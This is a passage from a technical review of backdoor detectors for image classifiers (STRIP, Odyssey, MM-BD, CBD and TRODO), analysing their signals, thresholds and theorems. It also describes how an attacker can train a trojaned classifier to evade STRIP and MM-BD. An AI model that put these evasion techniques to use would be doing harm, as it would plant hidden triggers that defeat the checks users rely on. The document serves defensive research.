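Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.49 bits, while 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 have an entropy of 0.09 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the image if the average is too low.

The formula measures how confident the classifier is on each blend, whether or not the blends agree on a class, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the predicted class varies from blend to blend. STRIP is therefore closely related to an MSP detector, but it treats high confidence, rather than low, as the warning sign. A blend of a frog and a ship resembles nothing in the training data, so a clean classifier should have low confidence on it.

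The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the average entropies of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Assuming a normal distribution and accepting false alarms on 1% of clean images gave a threshold of 0.28. None of the 2,000 triggered images scored above it. STRIP also missed no triggered traffic-sign images at that false-alarm rate, but it missed 1.85% of the MNIST digits with a small square trigger.

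STRIP worked with large triggers. Gao and colleagues tested a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, and the entropies of clean and triggered images were close but did not overlap. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035, and the highest for a triggered one was 0.0024. STRIP also worked with ten triggers that each had a different target class.

Triggers that work only on certain classes were harder to detect. In one test, the trigger turned images from seven CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" 98.2% of the time, but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference.

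An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train against it. Gao and colleagues did this by giving blends of triggered images random labels and adding them to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images no longer had low entropy. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A defender who examined those values would notice that something was wrong.

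### Odyssey: what a trojan does to the decision boundary

In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) looked for more general traces of a backdoor. They trained 3,460 classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, about half of them trojaned, and measured each one's margin. The margin is the length of the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, averaged over many clean images, so it is a distance between images rather than a level of confidence.

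No exact formula for this distance exists for a neural network. Edraki and colleagues estimated it by treating the nearby boundary as flat, stepping towards it, and repeating until the prediction changed. The average margins were:

| Training data | Clean | All-to-one trojan | All-to-all trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 |

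All-to-one trojans reduced the margin on all three datasets, but all-to-all trojans raised it on two of them. A scanner that looked only for a small margin would therefore miss many all-to-all backdoors. Edraki and colleagues suggest that an all-to-one backdoor forces the boundary to bend into regions belonging to other classes. They think the small number of triggered images in an all-to-all backdoor may instead act as a regulariser and smooth the boundary.

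The direction of the smallest change needed to move each image across the decision boundary was a more consistent sign of a trojan. These directions were more closely aligned across images in trojaned classifiers than in clean ones, as if one small change could move many images out of their class.

The Odyssey detector tests for this shared direction. It takes a small batch of clean images, finds the direction from each image to its nearest boundary, and combines these directions into a single perturbation of fixed length. It adds this perturbation to the remaining clean images. If the classifier misclassifies at least half of them, the detector reports a trojan.

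On CIFAR-10, the detector correctly judged 99.5% of clean classifiers, 96.1% of those with all-to-one trojans and 99.4% of those with all-to-all trojans. It did worse on other datasets, wrongly flagging about a fifth of the clean MNIST classifiers and missing about a quarter of the all-to-all trojans on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy was only 61% on a set of adversarially trained models from the TrojAI programme, where Edraki and colleagues had just five images per class to find the direction. They also thought that adversarial training had changed the shape of the boundary.

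Several members of the same team took a related approach in *Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020). They computed perturbations that fool a classifier on most images, then trained a second network to recognise which perturbations came from trojaned classifiers. Training that network requires a large collection of clean and trojaned models, whereas Odyssey's detector judges each model separately.

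### MM-BD: the largest gap between logits

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, returned to the classifier's outputs, but used the logits. They define the margin of a class c as its logit minus the highest logit of any other class:

margin of c = z_c − (highest other logit)

If the logits for cat, dog and horse are 9, 2 and 1, the margin of "cat" is 7. MM-BD looks for the largest margin each class can reach on any valid image, in these steps:

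1. Start from an image of random pixel values.
2. Change the pixels by gradient ascent to increase the margin of one class, keeping every value within the permitted range.
3. Repeat from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin found.
4. Do the same for every class.
5. Test whether the largest of these margins is an outlier.

The search needs no clean images or assumptions about what the trigger looks like. The final images don't have to resemble a photograph or the attacker's trigger.

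Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target class to stand out because its trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while real birds, for example, vary in species, pose and lighting. The network overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values. Suppose it classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least τ. Then the "frog" logit exceeds the "truck" logit by at least τ on a clean image of a frog, and the "truck" logit must exceed the "frog" logit by at least τ when the same image has a trigger and the label "truck". Because the classifier is linear, the contributions of the frog and the trigger add up, so the trigger alone must shift the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ. Deep networks are not linear, but the example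 explains why a trigger has to be such strong evidence for its class.

For the outlier test, MM-BD sets aside the largest margin and fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers, to the rest. If F is the share of that distribution below the largest margin, then for k classes

p = 1 − F^(k − 1)

The power is included because the largest of several numbers tends to be high anyway. With ten classes, F = 0.99 gives p = 0.086, and F = 0.999 gives p = 0.009. MM-BD reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05, so it would flag only the second case.

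### Why MM-BD uses logits instead of probabilities

The logit margin is closely related to the MSP, since both depend only on differences between logits. But when a search changes an image to maximize one class's score, the MSP soon gets close to 1, while the logit margin can keep growing. An ordinary class with a margin of 30 and a backdoor's target class with a margin of 90 would therefore have almost the same MSP. A search that maximized the MSP would also stall, because changing the pixels barely affects a probability that is already close to 1.

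Wang, Xiang and colleagues also considered maximising a class's logit alone. In a trojaned CIFAR-10 classifier with "deer" as its target, the other classes' logits were much lower than in a clean classifier, and maximising only the "deer" logit would miss this. Computing the margin after maximising the logit doesn't work well either. On Tiny ImageNet, raising the logit for "plunger" also raised the logit for "drumstick", probably because the objects look alike. This made the margin for "plunger" small, so classes without such a lookalike could be mistaken for outliers.

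### MM-BD's results and limits

The method's main advantage over Neural Cleanse was that it worked on more kinds of trigger. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 classifiers that each scanner judged correctly, with triggers that worked on every class other than the target:

| Classifier | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| Patch of random colours | 96.7% | 100% |
| One brightened pixel | 36.7% | 100% |
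| Faint blended patch | 33.3% | 100% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 100% | 90.0% |

For a trojaned classifier, the scanner also had to identify the target class. Neural Cleanse had only ten clean images per class in this comparison, while its own tests used the whole training set, so the table may understate its performance. MM-BD's detection rate was lower, between 76.7% and 90%, when the trigger worked on only one source class.

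MM-BD wrongly flagged 13.3% of the clean classifiers in the table. With ten classes, it has only nine margins from which to estimate a normal margin. It flagged no clean classifiers on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, but flagged 10% on traffic signs. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest this was because some signs had many more training images than others, which can also give a class an unusually large margin.

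The outlier test fails on backdoors with many targets. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger for each class raises that class's margin, so all ten margins can be abnormally large without any one standing out. Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared these margins with those from clean classifiers and found that the two groups were almost completely separate. But a defender needs clean classifiers to set a threshold between the groups, and MM-BD was designed for defenders who have none.

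An attacker with full control of training can also hide the large margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a trojaned classifier to reduce the target class's margin and increase the other classes' margins. The trigger still worked 96% of the time, and the outlier test gave p = 0.34. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes with this method, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training.

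### CBD: predictions under random noise

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD do not guarantee that they will detect a particular kind of backdoor. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) designed CBD, a certified backdoor detector, to provide this guarantee. CBD adds random noise to clean images and counts how often the classifier predicts each class, without using the predicted probabilities.

A practical trigger has to work despite some noise, so the classifier should also assign most images close to a triggered image to the target class. If the trigger makes only a small change, the clean image is itself close to the triggered one, and adding random noise to the clean image will sometimes make the classifier predict the target class.

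CBD measures this with a number called the local dominant probability:

1. Take one image from each class that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Make 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and record the share predicted as each class.
3. Average these shares over all the images.
4. Take the largest average.

If noise never changes the predictions of a four-class classifier, every class has an average share of 0.25. If instead the fourth class is a backdoor's target, and 40% of the noisy copies of images from the other three classes are assigned to it, its average share is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

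To decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious, the defender trains surrogate classifiers, clean models of the same design, on a small clean dataset. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 of them for most datasets. A conformal test then ranks the suspect classifier's score among the surrogates' scores. At a significance level of 5%, the suspect classifier must score higher than at least 95 of the 100 surrogates to be flagged.

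Because the surrogates learn from so few images, some have unusually high scores, which can make the test too lenient. CBD therefore lets the defender treat a chosen number of the highest scores as outliers. Discounting 20 lowers the requirement from 95 surrogates to 76, which catches more trojans but risks more false alarms.

### What CBD's guarantee covers

CBD is certain to flag a backdoor if

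Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest change, in Euclidean distance, that the trigger makes to any test image, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier is flagged if its score exceeds s. π measures the trigger's robustness, in that the classifier still assigns at least a fraction π of the noisy copies of each triggered image to the target class. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

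With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the guarantee covers triggers shorter than 1.90. If π is 0.70, the limit falls to 0.78. The guarantee therefore covers small, robust triggers. A defender doesn't know the size or robustness of a hidden trigger, so a classifier that passes may still contain one outside these limits. The theory also assumes a single trigger and a single target class, which excludes all-to-all attacks.

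A second theorem puts an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, provided that clean classifiers tend to score no higher than the surrogates. With many surrogates, the bound approaches the chosen 5% if the defender discounts none of them, and 24% if the defender discounts a fifth.

### CBD's results

Xiang and colleagues tested the guarantee on 50 trojaned classifiers per dataset, each with a random pattern of length at most 0.75 as its trigger. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length is about 3.5 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. "Certified" is the share of backdoors that met the condition for guaranteed detection, and "detected" is the share that CBD actually caught:

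| Dataset | Certified | Detected | Clean classifiers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and numbers of discounted surrogates, so they are somewhat optimistic. The triggers were also small enough to suit the theorem.

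CBD was less effective against visible patches. Against the kind of patch used in *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, it detected half of the trojaned classifiers and certified 5%, with no false alarms. Discounting a fifth of the surrogates raised these figures to 75% and 25%, but CBD then wrongly flagged 25% of clean classifiers. A patch can replace pixels completely, so the change it makes to an image is often too large for the guarantee to cover.

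CBD also can't detect WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Xiang and colleagues found that small amounts of random noise stop this trigger from working, which removes the effect that CBD measures. They point out that a defender could therefore block the attack by adding noise to incoming images.

### Comparing the signals

| Method | Inputs | What it measures | Main assumptions |
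|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean images with a computed patch | Size of the patch needed for each class | Small trigger, few target classes |
| STRIP | Incoming image blended with clean images | Entropy of the softmax probabilities | Trigger works on any image and survives blending |
| Odyssey | Clean images with one shared perturbation | Share of images misclassified | Trojans create a shared direction across the boundary |
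| MM-BD | Random noise altered by gradient ascent | Gap between the top two logits | Few target classes, fairly balanced training data |
| CBD | Clean images with random noise | Share of predictions for each class | One target class, and a small trigger that survives noise |

STRIP is the only one of the five that bases its decision on softmax probabilities, but it can't detect anything until a triggered image arrives. MM-BD scans the whole model in advance and is the only one that needs no clean images. Its search starts from noise, which is very far from the training data, although Wang, Xiang and colleagues did not present it as a test on OOD inputs.

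The published scores for these methods aren't comparable, because each team trained its own trojaned classifiers. In its main tests in 2019, Neural Cleanse judged all 12 clean and trojaned classifiers correctly. A year later, its accuracy was 66.8% on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by Edraki and colleagues, and STRIP's was 67.3%. Those classifiers had learned to respond to a trigger anywhere in the image. Edraki and colleagues thought this explained why STRIP did so much worse than in its original tests, where blending had usually left the trigger's effect intact.

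## 2024: TRODO scans a model by raising its confidence on unfamiliar images

STRIP and MM-BD treated unusual confidence as a sign of a trojan. TRODO, which Mirzaei and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, applies the same idea to unfamiliar images. It changes each image slightly to raise the classifier's MSP, averages the rise over many images, and reports a trojan if the average exceeds a threshold. With the published threshold, this can work only if the MSP on those images starts fairly low, but earlier measurements suggest it often starts much higher.

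The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target class, but does need the classifier's weights, because the search for each change uses gradients. The standard version also needs a small set of clean images from the training distribution, though a second version, TRODO-Zero, works without them.

### Blind spots

A poisoned training set can teach a classifier to label a frog with a yellow square on it "truck" with high confidence, even though the image is outside the clean training distribution. Mirzaei and colleagues hypothesise that fitting the trigger also distorts the decision boundary elsewhere, leaving "blind spots" where the classifier treats OOD inputs as ID. If so, a small change to an OOD image should raise the MSP more in a trojaned classifier than in a clean one.

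They liken this to benign overfitting, in which a model fits even the noise in its training data but stays accurate on new data. As support, they trained classifiers with eight attacks, using three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The trojaned classifiers were slightly less accurate on clean images than clean classifiers were. This is weak evidence for blind spots, because false labels in the training data could reduce accuracy slightly without changing how the classifier responds to unfamiliar images.

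Any difference between trojaned and clean classifiers is also a matter of degree, since Fort's one-step brightness changes had already misled a clean transformer. TRODO therefore needs a change large enough to exploit a blind spot in a trojaned classifier but too small to do the same to a clean one. Mirzaei and colleagues expect the difference to survive adversarial training, because classifiers trained this way are still weak on perturbed OOD images.

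### Adding a known trigger to an unfamiliar image

In the first experiment, the researchers added triggers they already knew to OOD inputs, such as Gaussian noise, and compared the MSPs from trojaned and clean classifiers. The triggers markedly raised the MSP in the trojaned classifiers for all eight attacks, whose triggers included a visible patch, a faint blended picture, a wave pattern, a slight warping and a shift in colour. A trigger can evidently make a trojaned classifier confident even when the image contains no familiar object.

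A scanner doesn't have the trigger, so it has to search for a change to the image that has a similar effect. Mirzaei and colleagues write that the search would ideally regenerate the trigger, but TRODO's limit on the size of the change is too small for a visible patch. Changing a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels by half the brightness range has a length of 2.6 (the square root of 27 × 0.5²). The limit for a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, is 0.0483, more than 50 times smaller.

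For patch attacks, TRODO therefore depends on the claim that a trojan makes the classifier easier to mislead around unfamiliar images in general. The experiment with known triggers doesn't test that claim.

### The MSP as an ID-Score

TRODO uses a number, which Mirzaei and colleagues call the ID-Score, to represent how likely an input is to be ID. They chose the MSP for this, partly because it had worked well in OOD detection and partly because it always lies between 0 and 1. Other scores, such as an input's distance from the nearest training examples, have no fixed upper limit, so a rise of 0.4 might be large for one classifier and trivial for another.

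Because MSP has a fixed range, TRODO can also use one target level for every classifier. It sets this level, called the boundary confidence level (γ), at 0.5, on the assumption that an MSP of 0.5 marks the region near the decision boundary. This is exact for two classes, since both have a probability of 0.5 at the boundary. With ten classes, two can tie for first place at any probability from 0.1 to 0.5. An image with an MSP above 0.5 is therefore not on a boundary, but an image can also be off the boundary with an MSP well below 0.5.

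MM-BD did not use the MSP for its own search because the MSP soon levels off near 1. TRODO partly avoids this problem by allowing only a small change to each image, but an image that starts with an MSP of 0.95 can still gain at most 0.05, however vulnerable the classifier is.

### Making the unfamiliar images

Mirzaei and colleagues prefer near-OOD images because they expect them to lie closer to the decision boundary, where a small change has more effect. If the defender has clean images from the training distribution, TRODO makes near-OOD images by damaging them in three ways:

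- **Elastic distortion** stretches and bends the picture unevenly.
- **Rotation** turns it by a random angle.
- **Cut-and-paste** moves a piece of a picture to a different place.

TRODO applies all three to each image, in random order. The resulting images keep the colours and textures of the training data, but the objects should no longer be recognisable.

Transforming an ID image may not always make it OOD. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, which a digit classifier should recognise with high confidence, and a bent and rotated frog may still look like a frog. Under the class-label definition that Zhang and colleagues use, such images are still ID, so a high MSP for them does not indicate a defect.

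TRODO-Zero starts from Tiny ImageNet instead of the classifier's own training data, using 1% of the dataset (1,000 images) by default. It applies the same three distortions because Tiny ImageNet shares some subjects with datasets such as CIFAR-10, so an undistorted photograph might be in-distribution.

### Raising the MSP

For each image, TRODO records the MSP and then makes ten PGD steps to increase it, keeping the altered image within a straight-line distance ε of the original. After the tenth step, TRODO records the MSP again. If x is the original image and x* the altered one, the signature S is the average rise over all the images:

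S = average of (MSP(x*) − MSP(x))

Suppose three images have MSPs of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.13 before the search, and 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90 after it. The rises are 0.83, 0.65 and 0.77, so S is 0.75. The average MSP rises from 0.15 to 0.90.

The calculation ignores which class becomes more probable. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD run a separate search for every class and look for one that stands out, so they struggle with all-to-all backdoors, which have many target classes. TRODO needs only one search per image, and it can add up the rises in confidence even if one image moves towards "truck" and another towards "frog". Having many targets therefore doesn't weaken the signature in the same way.

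Nothing in the method directs the search towards the attacker's target class. The gradient of the MSP is the gradient of the probability of whichever class the model currently rates most likely. If that class is "bird" for a distorted ship, with "truck" close behind, the search will normally raise the probability of "bird", even if the backdoor's target is "truck". TRODO can still detect the backdoor if the blind spots affect many classes, or if the target is already the most likely class for many unfamiliar images.

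### Choosing the size of the change

The limit ε has to suit the network design. If it is too small, the MSP hardly rises in any classifier, and if it is too large, the MSP approaches 1 in both clean and trojaned classifiers. Mirzaei and colleagues set it with a single surrogate classifier trained on a validation dataset, normally Tiny ImageNet. They use DeepFool to find the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average MSP on distorted images to at least 0.5. DeepFool approaches the decision boundary the same way as Odyssey's margin estimate.

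For a ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet as the validation dataset, this gave ε = 0.0483. The result hardly changed with the other validation datasets, at 0.0476 for house numbers and 0.0491 for pictures of clothing.

A limit of 0.0483 is small for a straight-line distance. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it changes each value by less than a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The triggers in CBD's main tests were up to 15 times longer. If 0.0483 were instead the largest permitted change to any one pixel value, it would equal about 12 brightness steps, somewhat more than the 8 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed. Mirzaei and colleagues define TRODO's limit as a straight-line distance, but their general description of PGD in an appendix uses the largest change per value. The second kind of limit allows much larger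 changes, so anyone rebuilding the scanner would need to check which one the TRODO code repository uses.

TRODO-Zero also depends on this step. It needs no images from the suspect classifier's training distribution, but the defender must still train a surrogate on some other dataset. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that every new network design requires a new surrogate and new settings, which takes time.

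### Setting the threshold

The surrogate also provides the threshold. TRODO measures the rise in MSP for individual images on the clean surrogate and converts each rise Sᵢ to

−ln(1 − Sᵢ)

This conversion stretches the upper end of the scale. A rise of 0.5 becomes 0.69, a rise of 0.9 becomes 2.30, and the converted value grows without limit as the rise approaches 1. A likely reason for the conversion is that a normal distribution fits these values better than it fits numbers that can't exceed 1. Mirzaei and colleagues fit a truncated normal distribution to the converted values and choose a threshold τ so that the largest of 50 such values has a 95% chance of staying below it.

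If each value has probability F of being below τ, the probability that all 50 are below it is F⁵⁰. Setting this to 0.95 gives F = 0.99897, so only about one value in a thousand should exceed the threshold. Ignoring the truncation, that point is 3.08 standard deviations above the mean. In an invented example where the converted values have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.18, τ is 0.60 + 3.08 × 0.18, or 1.15.

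This test is demanding because TRODO sets the threshold from single images but compares it with an average over many, which varies much less. TRODO should therefore almost never flag a clean classifier that behaves like the surrogate. But it will flag a trojaned classifier only if the average reaches a level that single images rarely reach on a clean classifier.

A single surrogate also can't show how much clean classifiers differ from each other. CBD usually trained 100 surrogates and compared the suspect classifier with all of them. TRODO's 95% applies to images on one network, so it doesn't imply that 5% of clean classifiers will be falsely flagged as trojaned.

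### Two scales for one threshold

The published threshold τ for a ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet is 1.1523. TRODO's pseudocode compares S directly with τ and reports a trojan only if S ≥ τ. Since S is an average difference between probabilities, it cannot exceed 1. A scanner that followed the pseudocode with this threshold would therefore classify every ResNet-18 as clean.

The comparison makes sense if TRODO converts S in the same way as the surrogate's scores. The condition for a trojan is then

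−ln(1 − S) ≥ 1.1523

which is the same as S ≥ 1 − exp(−1.1523), or about 0.684. The logarithm must be the natural one. With base 10 the cut-off would be 0.93, and a ten-class classifier's MSP can rise by at most 0.90.

| Average MSP before | Average MSP after | S | −ln(1 − S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.386 | Trojaned |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.511 | Clean |

Mirzaei and colleagues would expect the second row from a clean ten-class classifier, because they chose ε to bring the surrogate's average to 0.5.

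The order of averaging and conversion can also change TRODO's result. Suppose confidence rises by 0.9 on half the images and by 0.3 on the other half. The average rise is 0.6, which converts to 0.92, so the classifier passes as clean. Converting first gives 2.30 and 0.36, which average 1.33, so the same classifier counts as trojaned. The pseudocode averages first, while the derivation of the threshold uses converted values for single images. The cut-off of 0.684 is based on averaging first.

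Converted in the same way, the published thresholds for the three network designs are:

| Network design | ε | τ | Smallest S that counts as trojaned | Highest average starting MSP that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0483 | 1.1523 | 0.684 | 0.316 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.0527 | 1.0179 | 0.639 | 0.361 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.0609 | 0.9150 | 0.599 | 0.401 |

The last column follows because the MSP can't exceed 1. If a ResNet-18 has an average MSP of 0.50 on the distorted images before the search, S can be at most 0.50. TRODO would then report the classifier as clean even if the search made it label every image "truck" with an MSP of 1.

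### Where unfamiliar images start

Mirzaei and colleagues assume that a classifier's confidence on an OOD image starts low enough to be raised substantially. They write that the classifier's probabilities for such an image are close to evenly split, so with K classes the MSP is about 1/K. That would be 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100.

The original paper on the MSP points the other way. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that an even split is uncommon for OOD inputs, and the published version gives much higher averages:

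| Training data | Unfamiliar images | 1/K | Average MSP | Largest possible S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| MNIST | Black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

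In every row, S would stay below the threshold for all three network designs. Converting each image's confidence before averaging wouldn't bring the CIFAR-10 classifier up to the threshold either. The converted average is highest when every image starts at 0.1 or 1, the two ends of the possible range. With a starting mean of 0.72, about 31% of the images would start at 0.1, and the converted average could reach only 0.72, far below the threshold of 1.1523. Even with this order of steps, a ten-class ResNet-18 can't reach the threshold if its starting mean is above 0.55.

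This limit is inferred from two sets of published numbers, and nobody measured it on TRODO's own images. Hendrycks and Gimpel used different networks, and their unfamiliar images were not distorted copies of the training data. A warped photograph with pieces moved around may get a lower MSP than an intact photograph of a beach. But near-OOD images keep many familiar features, which tend to raise the MSP.

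The published value of ε is some evidence for a lower starting MSP. If the surrogate's average MSP had already been above 0.5, ε would have been zero, so the average must have been below 0.5, at least if Mirzaei and colleagues followed their own formula. Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes could help to explain a low MSP, but ε was also above zero for house numbers, which have only ten classes. Still, an average between 0.32 and 0.5 on the suspect ResNet-18 would be too high for the threshold, and the suspect classifier may be more confident than the surrogate.

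The paper's histograms show the MSPs that a trojaned CIFAR-10 classifier gives to near-OOD and far-OOD images before and after the search. The gap between before and after is larger for the near-OOD images. But the histograms have no numerical scale, so a reader can't tell whether the MSPs started near 0.1 or near 0.7. TRODO's reported accuracy is well above chance, which implies that many trojaned classifiers crossed whatever threshold the experiments used. So either the distorted images had low MSPs to begin with, or the experiments applied the threshold in a way that the paper doesn't describe.

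A high starting MSP would also make classifiers harder to compare. Suppose a trojaned classifier goes from 0.70 to 0.98 on the distorted images, while a less confident clean one goes from 0.15 to 0.55. The trojaned classifier ends up with almost full confidence on unrecognisable images, but its S is only 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the clean one. Large blind spots could themselves cause this problem, because an unfamiliar image that already lies inside one has a high MSP before the search begins.

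## TRODO's theory and test results

Mirzaei and colleagues support TRODO with two theorems and tests on thousands of classifiers. Neither theorem shows that a trojaned network is easier to mislead than a clean one, so the case for TRODO depends on the tests. On the main benchmark, TRODO judged 90.7% of classifiers correctly when each backdoor had a single target class, and 87.3% when the classifiers had also been adversarially trained. It was less accurate on models from the TrojAI programme, and its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images.

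### A bound for data that move away from the training set

Both theorems concern adversarial risk, the average amount by which the best small change to an input can raise a function h. The function can be a network's output or its loss. For inputs x from a distribution P and changes δ of length at most α,

R(P) = average of [max h(x + δ) − h(x)] ≈ α · average of ‖∇h(x)‖

The approximation holds when α is small, because h then rises almost linearly along its gradient. If h is the MSP, this risk is close to TRODO's signature S. However, TRODO makes changes large enough to raise a surrogate's average MSP to 0.5, so the approximation may not describe them well.

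The first theorem defines a near-OOD distribution through its moments. The first moment of a variable is its average, the second is the average of its square, and so on. For an image, the moments of order k are the averages of all products of k pixel values. Mirzaei and colleagues add an amount s to every moment of order k and leave all the other moments alone. The theorem states that

R(shifted P) ≥ α · |s| · M − α · ‖average of ∇h under P‖

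where M is the largest value over all x of

‖∇ Σ ∇^γ h(x) / γ!‖

and the sum covers all the derivatives of order k. If x is a single number and k is 1, M is just the largest curvature of h.

For h(x) = x²/2, the slope at x is x and the curvature is 1 everywhere. If the average of x is 0 under P and rises to 0.5 after the shift, the average size of the slope must be at least 0.5. The adversarial risk is then at least 0.5α, as the theorem states.

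The bound applies to any smooth enough function, so clean and trojaned networks both satisfy it. To separate them, a theorem would need an upper limit on the sensitivity of clean networks and a lower limit for trojaned networks that is above it. The bound also grows with the size of the shift, but TRODO uses near-OOD images because Mirzaei and colleagues expect them to be more vulnerable than far-OOD images.

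The published bound is too strong in some cases. The slope of h(x) = x³/3 is x². A shift that raises only the average of x leaves the average of x² unchanged, so the sensitivity doesn't change. But the curvature is 2x, which has no maximum, so the theorem would imply infinite risk. The error comes from treating M as a maximum over all x. The argument works if M is computed from the derivatives at x = 0, which gives M = 0 in this example.

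The theorem also has a problem with images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. For bounded data, Müntz's theorem from approximation theory implies that the other moments determine the moments of order k, so two distributions of images can't differ in the moments of one order alone. The only possible shift is s = 0, for which the theorem gives only a zero or negative lower bound on the risk.

### A bound for poisoned training data

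The second theorem compares different amounts of poisoning. The training set has n clean examples, whose labels follow an exact linear rule y = w*·x, and m poisoned examples, to which the attacker has added a trigger t and given the target label y_c. A model fits all of them by minimising the total squared error. The theorem states that, for large n,

R(P) ≥ c · (m/n) · ‖t‖

for some positive constant c. In other words, sensitivity should grow at least in proportion to the poisoning ratio and to the size of the trigger.

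Mirzaei and colleagues give proofs for a linear model and for a linear approximation of a two-layer network around its starting weights. Neither model uses softmax or the cross-entropy loss. A linear model also has the same slope everywhere, so it is equally sensitive on a photograph of a frog and on random noise, and therefore can't have blind spots.

A case with one input variable is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the clean inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the true slope is 1, and there is one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. With a great deal of data, the fitted slope is

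w = (1 + 0.1 · t · y_c) / (1 + 0.1 · (1 + t²))

which gives:

| Trigger size t | Fitted slope, target label 1 | Fitted slope, target label 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

A clean model would have a slope of 1. With a target label of 5, a small trigger makes the model more sensitive, but a large one makes it less sensitive. With a target label of 1, no trigger raises the slope above 0.94. The growth the theorem describes therefore fails even in the simplest linear case. The proof splits the solution into two factors and finds a lower bound for each, but as the trigger grows, one factor increases with t while the other shrinks with t².

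The example also differs from a real trojan because a model with a slope of 0.18 would be badly wrong on clean inputs, whereas a successful backdoor hardly affects clean accuracy. Even a correct version of the theorem wouldn't prove that trojaned networks are more sensitive than clean ones, because the constant c could be so small that the bound is below a clean model's sensitivity.

### Overfitting and sensitivity

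The argument for blind spots draws on research into benign overfitting. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) studied linear models with enough parameters to fit noisy training labels exactly. They proved that such a model can predict new data almost perfectly while its adversarial risk increases without limit as the training set grows, and they proved a similar result for linearised two-layer networks.

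Hao and Zhang attribute the sensitivity to noise in the labels. If the labels contain no noise, the fitted parameters are a projection of the true ones, so the model stays robust. TRODO's second theorem assumes noiseless clean labels. The attacker's false labels might act as noise, but they all follow one rule that the network can learn from the trigger. The theorem also assumes that the number of examples grows while the number of parameters stays fixed, so the model no longer has the freedom to fit every example exactly.

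Overfitting doesn't always make a model easier to attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that an adversarially trained linear classifier can overfit noisy data and still be close to optimal, both on ordinary inputs and under moderate attack. This matters for TRODO because its designers expect it to work on adversarially trained classifiers. But the proofs in both papers concern inputs from the training distribution, so they don't show what happens on unfamiliar images.

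The experiments on poisoning rates are a rough check on the second theorem. For all-to-one backdoors, TRODO's average accuracy was 88.8% when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data, 90.4% at 3%, 91.6% at 5% and 90.7% at 10%. The ratio m/n rises about elevenfold over this range, while accuracy rises by 2.8 points and then falls by 0.9. Mirzaei and colleagues report a spread of ±1.4 over ten runs for the 90.7% average, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

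Flat accuracy means that the experiments give the theorem little support, but it doesn't refute growing sensitivity, because a larger signature doesn't improve detection once a model is over the threshold. The result is still useful to a defender, since an attacker can't avoid TRODO simply by poisoning fewer images, at least down to 1%.

### The main benchmark

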